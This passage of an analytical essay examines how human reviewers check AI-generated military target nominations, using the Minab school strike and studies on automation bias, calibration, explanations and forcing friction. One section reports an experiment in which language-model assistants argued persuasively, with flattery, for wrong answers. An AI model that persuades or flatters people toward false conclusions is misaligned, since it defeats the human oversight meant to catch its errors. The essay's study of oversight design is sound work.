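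American officers were already supposed to look for such evidence. Just Security points out that US doctrine requires them to review intelligence from all sources instead of accepting an inherited database entry. An optional vetting step also tests the underlying intelligence, but The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether anyone started it for these targets.

A second reviewer with the same file would probably have approved the target too. As Albergotti observes, reviewers with only outdated information had little reason to doubt it. A military lawyer relying on the same label would have had no more reason. Several such approvals might look like broad agreement even though they all relied on one database entry. A reviewer with a different job might have done better, because a specialist in civilian harm would have looked for schools. According to Erfan, cuts had reduced Central Command's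 team of such specialists from ten people to one, and none of them reviewed the site.

A first judgement might have caught the mistake even with old pictures. The Decoder reports that the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. By 2018, a commercial satellite image already showed a football pitch and playground markings. If the military's images were as clear, they showed these features too, but the site was labelled a naval facility. Someone who saw the picture without the label might have called it a school. This is speculative, because it is not public which images the reviewers opened.

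After the strike, Palantir gave Maven a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inaccuracies that people missed. This will help if the file contradicts itself or if the software can consult newer data. If the software checks only the outdated file, it will again identify the target as a naval base. Some targeting experts have suggested an automatic comparison with public services such as Google Maps, which would be closer to real corroboration.

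No form of corroboration helps if commanders can waive it when they are in a hurry. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. If comparing an old image with a recent one takes ten minutes, 1,000 comparisons take about 167 hours, or one 12-hour shift for 14 analysts, not counting the time needed to obtain the images and resolve doubtful cases. But these sites could not move, and many had been on file for years, so analysts could have done much of the work before the war.

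### Why two reviewers can be little better than one

In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because the CIA had mistaken it for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. The military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site, according to The New York Times. People tend to put less effort into a shared task than into one they do alone, which psychologists call social loafing. A reviewer who knows that a colleague will look at the same target nomination is tempted to check it less carefully.

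Experiments suggest that adding a second person often reduces errors less than multiplying the two people's error rates would predict. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues compared two-person crews with people working alone on a simulated flight task. The crews were just as likely to follow wrong automated advice and to miss events that the automation didn't flag. Training about automation bias reduced the first kind of error but not the second.

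The crews worked together, so one member could have swayed the other. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018), people who monitored an automated system in parallel with a partner checked it less often than people working alone and detected fewer of its failures.

A machine can have the same effect as a human partner. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, had 42 people search images of circuit boards for defects. Half worked alone, and half received boards on which a robot had already marked the defects it had found. The robot missed five defects. People working alone found an average of 4.2 of these, and people working after the robot found 3.3. Both groups examined almost all of each board without rushing, but the people working after the robot seem to have paid less attention.

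In those results, a person working alone caught 84% of the difficult defects, and one working after the robot caught 66%. If two reviewers relied on each other and each dropped to 66% as a result, the formula gives a combined catch rate of 88% when their misses are independent. If their misses had a correlation of 0.5, the rate would be 77%, which is worse than one person working alone. This calculation is only illustrative, because each person had just five chances to find a missed defect, and working with a human may affect people differently than working with a robot.

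An army can reduce loafing by making each person's work visible. It could tell reviewers that it will score each of them separately on the same seeds, and then do so. It could also withhold which nominations will get a second review, so that nobody can safely leave the work to a colleague.

### Double reading of mammograms

Breast screening has used routine second review for longer than any other field. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram, and if they disagree, a third reader or a joint discussion decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. Cancers are rare in screening, as false nominations are in a good targeting queue. But a woman with a suspicious scan has further tests that usually show whether she has cancer, whereas there may be no further check between approving a target and striking it.

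Recent trials have tested whether software can replace one of the two radiologists. Dembrower and colleagues (2023) had two radiologists and an AI system assess the mammograms of about 55,600 Swedish women. One radiologist plus the software found 261 cancers, and the two radiologists found 250. A likely reason is that a person and software make the same mistakes less often than two people with the same training do.

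A targeting queue already uses the advantage of a second reader, because the software nominates the target and a person reviews it. A second AI system would help only if it made different errors from the first. Two systems trained on the same images and supplied by the same database could both label the Minab school a naval base.

Sweden's MASAI trial suggests how to use second reviewers more sparingly. It randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to standard double reading or to a procedure in which AI scored each scan for risk. Two radiologists read the scans with the highest scores, and one read the rest. Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported that the AI procedure found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under double reading, with 44% fewer readings. A higher detection rate can come from finding harmless cancers, so the rate of cancers diagnosed between screenings also matters.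 Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported that this rate was no higher in the AI group, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76 under double reading.

An army could likewise reserve second review for the riskiest nominations, but it should not choose them by the targeting software's confidence, since the most dangerous errors include some to which the software assigns high confidence. Better criteria would be the age of the newest image, the distance to the nearest known school or clinic, and whether all the evidence comes from one source. A rule based on the age of the intelligence would have selected Minab for second review.

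### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

A reviewer who sees the AI's label first may look for evidence that fits it. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asked people to judge defendants in invented criminal cases with advice from a supposed AI system. Wrong advice lowered their accuracy more when they received it before making their own judgement than afterwards.

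Judging first also has a drawback, because people who have committed themselves to an answer may defend it. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists look for abnormalities in X-rays with the help of AI. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion.

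The trade-off between catching false nominations and rejecting valid ones depends on how often the machine is right. If 1% of nominations are false, raising the catch rate by ten percentage points stops one more false nomination per thousand, while raising the wrongful rejection rate by one point blocks about ten valid ones. An army would accept that trade only if it considered approving a false nomination at least ten times as bad as rejecting a valid one.

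More recent work suggests that the order may matter less when the advice is good. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett and colleagues (2025) gave 70 physicians diagnostic cases. Physicians scored about 85% when an AI system's opinion came first and 82% when it came second, compared with 75% for those using conventional resources. The difference between the two orders was not statistically significant. This is compatible with the finding by Agudo and colleagues that the order mattered when the advice was wrong.

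A German screening programme studied by Eisemann and colleagues (2025) used a compromise in which the software could raise an alert after a radiologist had judged a scan normal, if it found the scan highly suspicious. The alert appeared in about 1.5% of the examinations read with AI and led to the detection of 204 cancers. Radiologists had to reconsider only when there was a specific reason to. In targeting, the reviewer would similarly classify the site first, and the screen would show the software's label only if it differed from the reviewer's.

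Hiding the software's label is harder in a targeting queue than in a clinic, because reviewers know that the software considers every building in the queue a target. To make the first judgement meaningful, the army would have to mix in ordinary buildings that the software had not nominated and ask reviewers what each building was. If one building in five were ordinary, reviewers would have to look at 25% more sites. They could also answer "unclear", which should lead to a search for more evidence.

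### Blind or informed second review

A second reviewer can be informed of the first reviewer's decision or blind to it. In 2004 the FBI wrongly matched Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, to a fingerprint connected with the Madrid train bombings. A computer search had listed his print among 20 candidates, and an examiner declared a match. Two more FBI examiners and a court-appointed expert confirmed it, but Spanish police identified another man. The US Justice Department's inspector general noted in *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006) that the FBI examiners who verified the match knew that a colleague had already made it.

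The case resembles target review because a machine searched a huge database for a close match and people then judged the result. Such a search is good at finding a wrong candidate that looks right. Each confirmation seemed to add assurance, but the reviewers' errors were closely correlated. In an army, rank would strengthen that correlation if a junior reviewer had to contradict a senior officer.

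Informed review is still useful because a second reviewer who can read the first one's reasons can check a specific claim, such as whether the vans carried crates, and may notice a flaw in the argument. The two methods can be combined by having the second reviewer record a blind decision before reading the first reviewer's reasons.

Blind review takes the most labour. If a careful review lasts five minutes, a blind second review doubles the work, although the added delay can be much shorter if both people work at the same time. Someone must then settle the disagreements. With the error rates in the table above and independent errors, two reviewers would disagree on about 97 of every 1,000 nominations, and only about three of those nominations would be false. Settling all 97 at ten minutes each would take 16 hours, on top of 167 hours for the reviews.

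An informed second reviewer might need only a minute to read a colleague's reasons and glance at the images, but could also agree in that time without checking. Blind review of the riskiest fifth of nominations would add the same average of one minute per nomination, and seems a better use of the time if the army can identify that fifth.

Recording a first judgement may add very little time to a review. In Fogliato and colleagues' experiment, radiologists who had to give a provisional answer took no longer overall than those who did not, presumably because they would have studied the X-ray anyway. Reviewers who have been approving nominations within seconds would take longer, but only because they would now be looking at the evidence.

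The time needed to get a second source varies widely. Checking a current map or recent image may take a few minutes, while sending a drone or waiting for a satellite can take hours or days. A building will usually still be there after that delay, but a truck carrying rockets may have moved, so for moving targets an army may have to rely on whatever independent sensors already cover the area.

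## Showing the machine's confidence and evidence

The targeting software already holds information that reviewers may never see, such as the age of its newest image or how often it was right in similar conditions. Showing reviewers more of this information adds only seconds to a review, whereas getting a new satellite image can take days. But a screen full of supporting material can make a false nomination look better founded than it is.

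### What a screen can show

For the house nominated as a weapons store, the screen could show any of these:

| Display | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 91% likely to be a weapons store | Gives no reasons and may not hold in a new area |
| Reliability in these conditions | Right in 78 of 100 tests on night footage of towns | Needs separate tests for each set of conditions |
| Evidence | Footage of the vans, log of the phone's connections | Helps only if the reviewer opens it |
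| Age and source | Newest image five months old, phone linked to the fighter by one informant | Reveals that the file is old, not what has changed |
| Evidence against | A clinic sign in one image | Must already be somewhere in the data |
| Rival hypothesis | A bakery that takes deliveries at night | Can sound plausible even when the nomination is valid |

A U.S. Army Research Laboratory report on interfaces that help operators understand machines includes a review of ways to display a machine's uncertainty. The items in the last two rows of the table take more work than the others. Software built to find weapons stores looks for signs that a building is one, so someone has to design a separate search for signs that it isn't.

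### When 90% stops meaning 90%

Confidence scores are well calibrated if they match how often the software is right, so that nine in ten nominations scored 90% are valid. Developers can check this by running the software on buildings whose use they know. But scores that pass this test can be poorly calibrated in a new theatre of war, even if the software works as before.

Suppose the test set contains 500 weapons stores and 500 ordinary buildings. The software scores 36% of the stores at 90% and mistakenly gives 4% of the ordinary buildings the same score. The army then uses it in a theatre where only one building in ten is a weapons store.

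| | Test set | New theatre |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons stores | 500 | 100 |
| Ordinary buildings | 500 | 900 |
| Weapons stores scored 90% | 180 | 36 |
| Ordinary buildings scored 90% | 20 | 36 |
| Share of buildings scored 90% that are weapons stores | 90% | 50% |

Half of the nominations scored 90% are now false, simply because there are so many more ordinary buildings for the software to get wrong. The general rule uses odds, meaning the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is not:

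new odds = old odds × (odds of a weapons store in the new theatre / odds in the test set)

In the test set, where half the buildings were weapons stores, a score of 90% meant odds of 9 to 1 that a building was one. In the new theatre, only one building in ten is a weapons store, so the odds before seeing the score are 1/9 of what they were in the test set. Multiplying 9 by 1/9 gives even odds, so the same score now means a 50% chance. If only one building in a hundred were a weapons store, it would mean about 8%.

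A reviewer who believes the confidence score on the screen will expect one nomination in ten to be false and set the decision criterion to match. If this reviewer weighs both kinds of error equally and has a d′ of 2 from evidence other than the score, they would catch about 17 of the 36 false nominations in the table. A reviewer who knew the true rate of false nominations would catch about 30, but would reject six valid nominations instead of one.

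An army could correct the scores with the formula if it knew how common weapons stores were in the new theatre, but that is often what it is trying to find out. The formula also assumes that weapons stores look the same in both places, and that ordinary buildings do too. Probasco and colleagues give the example of software that identifies flooded buildings from the air. Software trained on Houston might do badly in Germany or Russia, where the landscape is different. They recommend testing systems under different operational conditions and telling users where they perform well and where they perform poorly. To measure how often a 90% score is right, to within five percentage points, testers need about 140 nominations with that score that someone has confirmed as right or wrong.

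Even a well-calibrated score can be useless. Suppose 100 of 1,000 nominations are false. If the software scored every nomination 90%, it would be perfectly calibrated, but the scores wouldn't help the reviewer find the false ones. If it gave 800 nominations a score of 98% and the other 200 a score of 58%, and was equally well calibrated, 84 of the 100 false nominations would be in the smaller group. A reviewer with an average of one minute per nomination could spend three minutes on each of those 200 and half a minute on each of the rest. The 16 false nominations among the rest would then get less attention than before, and they might include the kind of error that led to the Minab strike, an outdated label that doesn't lower the software's score.

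### Thresholds as a commander's decision

Someone has to decide what score is high enough. If the score were the only check before a strike, a threshold t would make sense only for a commander who considered attacking a false target

t / (1 − t)

times as bad as losing a valid one. A threshold of 50% treats the two errors as equally bad, one of 90% treats attacking a false target as nine times as bad, and one of 99% as 99 times as bad. No engineer can work out the right figure from test data, because it depends on how much harm to civilians the commander will accept for a military gain.

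A commander who expects human reviewers to catch errors can set a lower confidence threshold. With the ninefold weighting, and reviewers expected to catch 84% of false nominations while rejecting 16% of valid ones, the threshold could fall to about 63%, since the reviewers should remove most of the extra errors. If the reviewers instead approve everything, strikes will go ahead on buildings with up to a 37% chance of being something else. A low threshold and a complacent reviewer are therefore much more dangerous together than either is alone.

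The policy can also change without anyone intending it. In the theatre where a score of 90% really means 50%, a commander who keeps the threshold at 90% is treating the two errors as equally bad for buildings at that score. Screen design can also change the policy. If a developer colours scores above 90% green and the rest amber, hurried reviewers may come to treat green as permission to approve, in which case the developer has in effect set their threshold.

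In *Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks*, Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues (2018) note that designers can adjust an alert's sensitivity to produce more misses or more false alarms. They asked 140 students and online workers to find tanks in pictures of grassland, aided by tank symbols that were correct between 25% and 100% of the time. Symbols wrongly placed over houses harmed performance more than missing symbols did. This favours a high threshold for a search aid, because people can still find an unmarked tank themselves. In a review queue, a high threshold has a hidden drawback, because nobody looks at the buildings that fall below it.

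### Approving more or judging better

A new display can make reviewers approve more nominations, or make them better at telling valid nominations from false ones. An army could easily confuse these two effects, as the invented figures below show for 1,000 nominations, 100 of them false.

| | Original screen | Persuasive display | Informative display |
|---|---|---|---|
| False nominations approved, out of 100 | 40 | 60 | 25 |
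| Valid nominations rejected, out of 900 | 90 | 36 | 54 |
| Correct decisions | 87.0% | 90.4% | 92.1% |
| d′ | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.2 |

With the persuasive display, reviewers make a larger share of correct decisions even though they approve 50% more false nominations. They are no better at telling valid nominations from false ones, but they approve more of both, and most nominations are valid. An army that measured only overall accuracy would call this display a success. To see the problem, it would have to measure the catch rate and the wrongful rejection rate separately. In the second *Black Box Warfare* experiment, explanations made Israeli participants less averse to the software, but the experiment does not show whether they also helped participants distinguish valid nominations from false ones or only made them approve more.

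Reviewers' opinions of an aid are also an unreliable guide to how it affects their performance. In Monfort and colleagues' experiment, the type of error and the distance of the tanks strongly affected performance but had less effect on people's trust in the symbols. The researchers suggest that soldiers may not notice how such aids change their performance.

Wording alone can change how much evidence people need before they call something a target. *Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009) describes a Canadian experiment in which 28 reservists patrolled a simulated village and judged whether each soldier they met was a friend, a neutral or an enemy. Before each set of 12 encounters, they read a short briefing. When it warned of a general threat, they reported more enemies but did not become significantly better at recognising real ones. They also mistook slightly more friends and neutrals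 for enemies, though that increase was only marginally significant. A heading such as "suspected weapons store" above an image could affect reviewers in the same way.

Telling people about a machine's bias does not always lead them to correct for it. Justin Hollands, a Canadian defence researcher, studied software that marks possible targets for a soldier. He told Motherboard in *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot?* that participants became more likely to identify targets in line with the software's bias after his team told them about it. Participants still detected targets much better with the software than without it, whatever its bias.

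### Finding camouflaged soldiers and recognising friends

One of the earliest studies close to targeting, *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems* (Dzindolet et al., 2001), showed 91 students 226 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army post, and asked whether each slide contained a camouflaged soldier. Some students had an automated aid that was right about 90%, 75% or 60% of the time. Whatever the aid's accuracy, students wrongly relied on it more often (27%) than they wrongly ignored it (13%).

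If those rates are the share of the aid's wrong answers that students accepted and the share of its right answers that they rejected, the students caught 73% of its errors. If the same rates held for a 90% accurate aid, in every 100 slides the students would have corrected about seven of its 10 errors and wrongly rejected about 12 of its 90 right answers. They would have been wrong on 14% of slides, compared with 10% for the aid alone. A targeting reviewer with that record would make the system less accurate overall, but could still be worth having if approving a false nomination is at least 1.6 times as bad as rejecting a valid one.

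*The role of trust in automation reliance* reported three later studies with similar slides, which found that trust was an important factor in whether people use such an aid. The obvious next step was to tell people how much trust the aid deserved.

Canadian researchers tried this with an aid that helps infantry avoid shooting their own side. A device on the rifle sends a laser signal, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet answers it. If no answer comes, the person could be an enemy, a civilian or a friend whose transponder has failed. The chance that it is a friend depends on who is in the area. Suppose 5% of transponders fail and there are no civilians nearby. If half of the people a soldier meets are friends, about 5% of those who do not answer will be friends. If nine in ten are friends, the same equipment gives a figure of 31%.

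In an experiment by Wang, Jamieson and Hollands that Bryant summarises, people found it hard to estimate how reliable such an aid was. When the researchers told them its true reliability, they trusted it and relied on it appropriately. To judge this, the researchers calculated how readily an ideal soldier would shoot, given the aid and the mix of friends and enemies, and compared participants with that standard. The method is valuable because it counts relying on the aid too little as a mistake, as well as relying on it too much. An army could do the same with reviewers, using the β formula to calculate how suspicious they should be.

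Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson then compared ways of showing the aid's reliability. People relied on the aid more appropriately when its reliability was part of the identification symbol than when it appeared separately. Sensitivity, the ability to tell friends from enemies, rose when the symbol faded and broke up as reliability fell. An army should look for this second kind of result, because it means people's judgment improved instead of just their willingness to shoot changing. On a targeting screen, the label "weapons store" could fade as its supporting evidence aged, so that anyone reading the label would also see how weak it was.

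The effect of an aid's errors also depends on how well people can see for themselves. In *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, 12 military police soldiers fired live rounds while wearing goggles that dimmed their sight to varying degrees. Their rifles carried an identification aid that was right either every time or 60% of the time. The aid's reliability significantly affected how many friendly targets they engaged, and the size of this effect varied with how well they could see. Reliability had no significant effect on how many enemy targets they missed. A reviewer who knows the target only from a few images is in a position closer to that of the soldiers whose sight was dimmed.

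The aids in these experiments were far simpler than current AI software, so the results do not show how often that software errs. They are more useful as evidence of how people respond to a stated reliability, but the tasks differ. A rifle aid gives one of two answers about a person in plain view, while a target nomination may combine months of data about a building the reviewer has never seen.

### Confidence that changes from case to case

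A reviewer who knows only a system's overall reliability cannot tell which nominations to doubt. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested a continually updated display of a decision aid's confidence with 30 instructor pilots in a moving flight simulator. The aid, based on a neural network, helped the pilots detect and handle ice on the aircraft over 28 landing approaches. Half of the pilots saw the display, while the others knew only the aid's overall reliability.

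Those with the updated display had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They also estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely and were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working. This is good evidence that showing the machine's confidence in each case can improve people's actions as well as their beliefs about the machine.

The last of those findings is the hardest to apply to targeting. A pilot who has responded wrongly to icing soon feels the aircraft handle badly and can try something else, but a reviewer who has approved the wrong house gets no such signal. The display probably also helped because the aid's confidence was a useful guide to its accuracy. Spain and Bliss (2009), in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, gave 41 people an imperfect aid for detecting targets and varied both its stated confidence and whether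 they described it as an expert or a novice. People were more willing to follow the aid when it was described as an expert and stated high confidence. That helps if high confidence goes with high accuracy. In a theatre where the software is right only 50% of the time when it states 90% confidence, it leads people to follow the machine when they shouldn't.

The form of the advice also matters. In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, 27 pilots flew 20 simulated approaches in icing. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display, which describes the situation, and nine had a command display, which recommends an action. Both displays helped when their information was accurate. When it was wrong, pilots with either display did worse than those with no aid, especially if they had the command display. A targeting screen that read "vans unloaded at night,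 newest image five months old" would be more like a status display than one that read "recommend approval", and its errors might mislead reviewers less.

### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Many experiments have found that explaining a machine's answers does not help people spot its mistakes, although developers often hope it will. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) note in *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making* that earlier studies generally found people just as likely to accept wrong advice with an explanation as without one. They proposed that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain, and that most explanations had not made checking much easier.

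They tested this with mazes. In the first study, 340 people chose which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Half the participants also saw the AI's proposed route drawn on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, the route passed through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the error.

On small and medium mazes, the drawn route made no notable difference to how often people accepted wrong suggestions. On the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, it led people to accept fewer wrong suggestions and improved their accuracy. Solving a maze of that size alone is slow, while following a line through it is fairly quick. In later studies, overreliance also depended on how hard the explanation was to follow and how much money people could earn. One version of the explanation replaced the drawn route with a list of directions such as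 "left, up, right", which people had to trace through the maze themselves. Another coloured the part of the route beyond the wall blue to make the error obvious.

A targeting display could imitate the blue line by showing the image the software based its label on beside the newest one, with the changes outlined. At Minab, that would have drawn attention to the fence, the new entrances and the sports field, if the newer image was in the system. A heat map of the pixels that most influenced the software would be much less useful. It would highlight the vans whether they carried rockets or flour, so it would not help the reviewer tell which.

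The maze results depend on errors being far more common than they are in a good targeting queue. In its simplest form, the researchers' theory implies that people check when

chance that the machine is wrong × value of catching the error > effort of checking

The AI in the mazes was wrong one time in five. If 1% of nominations are false, each check is 20 times less likely to find an error, so checking would have to be 20 times easier to be equally attractive, assuming that catching an error is worth the same. Catching an error matters more when lives are at stake, but a reviewer who never learns about wrong approvals may not feel that. Better explanations should therefore work best alongside measures that make errors seem less rare, such as seeding.

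Explanations also have to fit the time available. *From Explainable AI to Human-Centered System Reliability* (Wilchek, Luther and Batarseh, 2026), co-written by a US Army researcher, argues that explanations prepared offline are poorly suited to urgent work such as military operations. Some designers instead add friction by withholding part of an explanation to make people think.

### When a language model makes the case

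Large language models can write a fluent justification for any nomination and answer the reviewer's questions about it. Probasco and colleagues noted in 2024 that companies including Palantir and Scale AI were already advertising military decision-support systems built on such models.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people resist such a model when it is wrong. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an assistant for up to five minutes each. The researchers instructed some assistants to always argue for the right answer, some to always argue for the wrong one, and some to argue for the right answer half the time and the wrong one the other half.

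When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to rely on the accurate assistant 67% of the time and the inaccurate one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the assistant that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the one that was always right. Targeting reviewers mostly work without feedback, and the researchers concluded that without it an assistant's record made no difference to its persuasiveness.

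Conversations with the assistants persuaded people more than a bare statement of the answer did, but the assistants were little more persuasive when they argued for the truth than when they argued for a falsehood. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with persuading people. By the standard of the table above, letting a reviewer chat with the software therefore looks more like a persuasive display than an informative one. In another experiment, people followed a language model's advice 83% of the time and a human adviser's 65% of the time.

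The questions were hard. Students with no training for the task got only 47% right in a preliminary test, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. An experienced analyst looking at a familiar kind of target should be harder to mislead. The results offer some support for this, since true arguments had an advantage when participants were already very confident in their own answer. That is also a reason to let reviewers form a view before they read the model's argument.

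A language model can state its confidence as a percentage, and an army can test that figure by counting how many of the nominations the model rated at 90% were valid. The tone of the model's prose is harder to test. Jones and colleagues list language models' habit of projecting confidence among the features that could lead people to trust them too much. A targeting screen could avoid some of the problem by limiting the model to short factual statements, each with a date and a link to the image or intercept behind it. The reviewer could then check a claim with one click.

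### Displays that argue against the nomination

Most of these displays present the case for a nomination, but software could also look for the case against it. Probasco and colleagues mention a narrower programme of this kind, REASON, run by the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA. It is meant to evaluate and challenge intelligence analysts' conclusions so that the analysts improve their findings and arguments.

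For the house, such a program might search for maps that show a clinic, images in which the vans carry a bakery's name, and other people who have used the phone. Beside the recommendation, it would show either the best objection or a rival hypothesis with the observation that would decide between the two. For the phone, it could show "another person may be carrying it; no image shows the user". The program would have no information about the cousin, but it could show that nobody has seen the fighter at the house. No other display discussed here would do as much to help the reviewer notice that error, although the reviewer would still need a new source to resolve it.

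When software that usually finds objections shows none, a reviewer may take their absence as proof that the target is sound, much as some US staff reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence. The screen should therefore list what data the program searched and how old they were. For example, it could show "No school found; map last updated in 2016" instead of "no concerns", which would give the reviewer a reason to keep looking.

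The other danger is that objections may persuade reviewers whether or not they are right. Suppose reviewers would otherwise approve all of 1,000 nominations, 10 of them false. If the objections led them to reject a tenth of the false nominations and a tenth of the valid ones, reviewers would stop one false nomination and 99 valid ones. If they rejected 60% of the false nominations and 2% of the valid ones, they would stop six and about 20. Jones and colleagues' results suggest that objections from a language model could be closer to the first case, unless reviewers can check them against the evidence.

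An army could test this by having the program write objections to a set of seeded nominations, half false and half valid, and comparing how often reviewers rejected each kind with and without the objections. It could easily measure the added review time in the same trial. Reading an objection of two or three lines might take ten seconds, or nearly three hours for every thousand nominations, not counting time spent following up on objections.

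## Delays, forced answers and hard stops

A better display helps only the reviewers who read it. Friction is a deliberate delay, question or block that makes approval take more effort, so nobody can approve the house as a weapons store with a single key press. Researchers call friction a cognitive forcing function when it interrupts a quick, habitual response to make people think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces these functions to medicine and aviation, where staff use checklists or pause to reconsider a diagnosis.

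### From a warning to a locked button

The table orders five forms of friction by strength.

| Form | Example on a targeting screen | How it should help | How a reviewer could get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | "Newest image five months old", with an OK button | Draws attention to a fact | Click OK without reading |
| Timed delay | The software's label appears after 30 seconds | Leaves time to look at the evidence | Look away, or open several nominations so the timers run together |
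| Written reason | "Why is this not a bakery?" | Makes the reviewer put an argument into words | Paste the same sentence every time |
| Checklist | Boxes for image date, map and nearby schools | Stops people forgetting a step | Tick every box at the end |
| Block | A legal adviser or senior officer has to unlock the approve button | Brings in a second person | Call the most obliging officer, or get one clearance for the whole list |

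Hospitals use delays, forced answers and hard stops, but they don't distinguish soft stops from hard stops consistently. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* uses "hard stop" for an alert that blocks an order, sometimes until the user takes a significant step such as calling a pharmacist. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* uses the term for any alert that needs a response. An army that bought a "hard stop" could therefore get either an alert that blocks an action or one that the user can clear with a click.

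### Three forcing designs compared

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), the best-known experiment on friction in AI-assisted decisions, was about nutrition rather than weapons. In it, 199 online workers looked at pictures of meals. For each meal, they had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with a similar-tasting one that was low in them. A simulated AI suggested replacements and gave reasons. In a quarter of the questions, it suggested replacing an ingredient that was not the main source of carbohydrates.

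The researchers compared six designs, and each participant used up to two of them. One design had no AI. Two showed the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, and one of these also stated the AI's confidence when the AI was unsure. Each of the other three required a different step before participants saw the suggestion. They had to click a button, give their own answer, or wait 30 seconds while a message said that the AI was processing the image.

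| Share of answers | No AI | Immediate explanation | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient, when the AI was right (calculated) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing more than tripled the share of people who found the right ingredient (0.66 standard deviations) and reduced the share who followed the AI's mistake (0.36 standard deviations). The share who chose both the right ingredient and the best replacement rose from 3% to 9% (0.37 standard deviations), but this was less than half of the way to the 18% that people without AI achieved on the same questions. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another.

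Forcing made no difference over all the questions. The reason may be that it also reduces reliance on correct suggestions, which is how Vasconcelos and colleagues describe the experiment's result. The last row of the table, calculated from the other rows and the AI's 25% error rate, is consistent with this, though its fall from 72% to 67% is within the margin of error.

That small loss could matter more than the gain when errors are rare. If the same rates held in a queue of 1,000 nominations with 10 false ones, forcing would correct about two decisions on false nominations and spoil about 50 on valid ones. An army would accept that only if it considered approving a false nomination about 26 times as bad as rejecting a valid one. The comparison is loose, because choosing among ten ingredients differs from approving or rejecting a target.

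Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than immediate explanations (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also liked and trusted the forcing designs slightly less, but those differences were not statistically significant. Comparing individual ratings with results gives clearer evidence of a conflict between comfort and performance. When the AI was wrong, participants who liked and trusted their design less tended to perform better, so an army that chose a review interface by its reviewers' preferences might well choose the one that misled them most.

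Buçinca and colleagues also divided participants by "need for cognition", a trait that reflects how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of completely right answers from 2% to 11% among people high in this trait, but only from 3% to 6% among the rest, which was not a significant improvement. The gap was smaller for noticing the right ingredient, where the first group rose from 8% to 29% and the second from 9% to 26%. Forcing therefore seems to have helped both groups notice a mistake, which is mostly what a reviewer needs to do, but to have helped mainly those who enjoy thinking find the best answer. People high in need for cognition gained most, but they also liked and trusted the forcing designs significantly less than the immediate explanations.

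The timed delay in this experiment held back the AI's suggestion for 30 seconds, which gave people time to form their own view of the meal. A targeting screen should likewise hold back its label until the delay ends. If it shows "weapons store" at once and then locks the approve button for 30 seconds, the reviewer already has an answer and is only waiting to enter it. The visual search studies cited earlier are a further reason to doubt that kind of delay, because penalties for very fast answers left misses fairly high.

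The experiment also doesn't support asking for a written reason. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* cites the experiment as showing that people rely less on AI when they have to consider why a suggestion might be wrong, but none of the experiment's three designs asked people to consider that.

### Withholding the answer or the evidence

In 2025, Sander de Jong and colleagues tested partial explanations as a form of friction, showing people only part of the AI's solution so that they had to think about the rest. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), people relied less on wrong answers when shown a partial solution than when given no explanation, and less still when shown the complete solution. The paper's title refers to reduced overreliance, which is true only by comparison with giving no explanation.

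This fits the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which a complete route made the AI's errors easy to find. A reviewer could likewise use the full set of images to check a label, so hiding half of them would add effort and remove what the reviewer needs to catch the error. Delaying the label also adds effort but leaves the reviewer with all the images.

In *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026), de Jong adds that participants in the 2025 research engaged with the forcing when they felt able to reason for themselves, and otherwise relied on the AI. If reviewers behave the same way, friction will be least effective for unfamiliar kinds of target, where they most need help. Reviewers may first need training to recognise such targets.

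*AI Watchdog* mentions a more discouraging result from a task closer to targeting. The experiment had 373 participants and concerned psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence, which, like nominating a suspected fighter, involve judging whether a person is dangerous. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people low in need for cognition.

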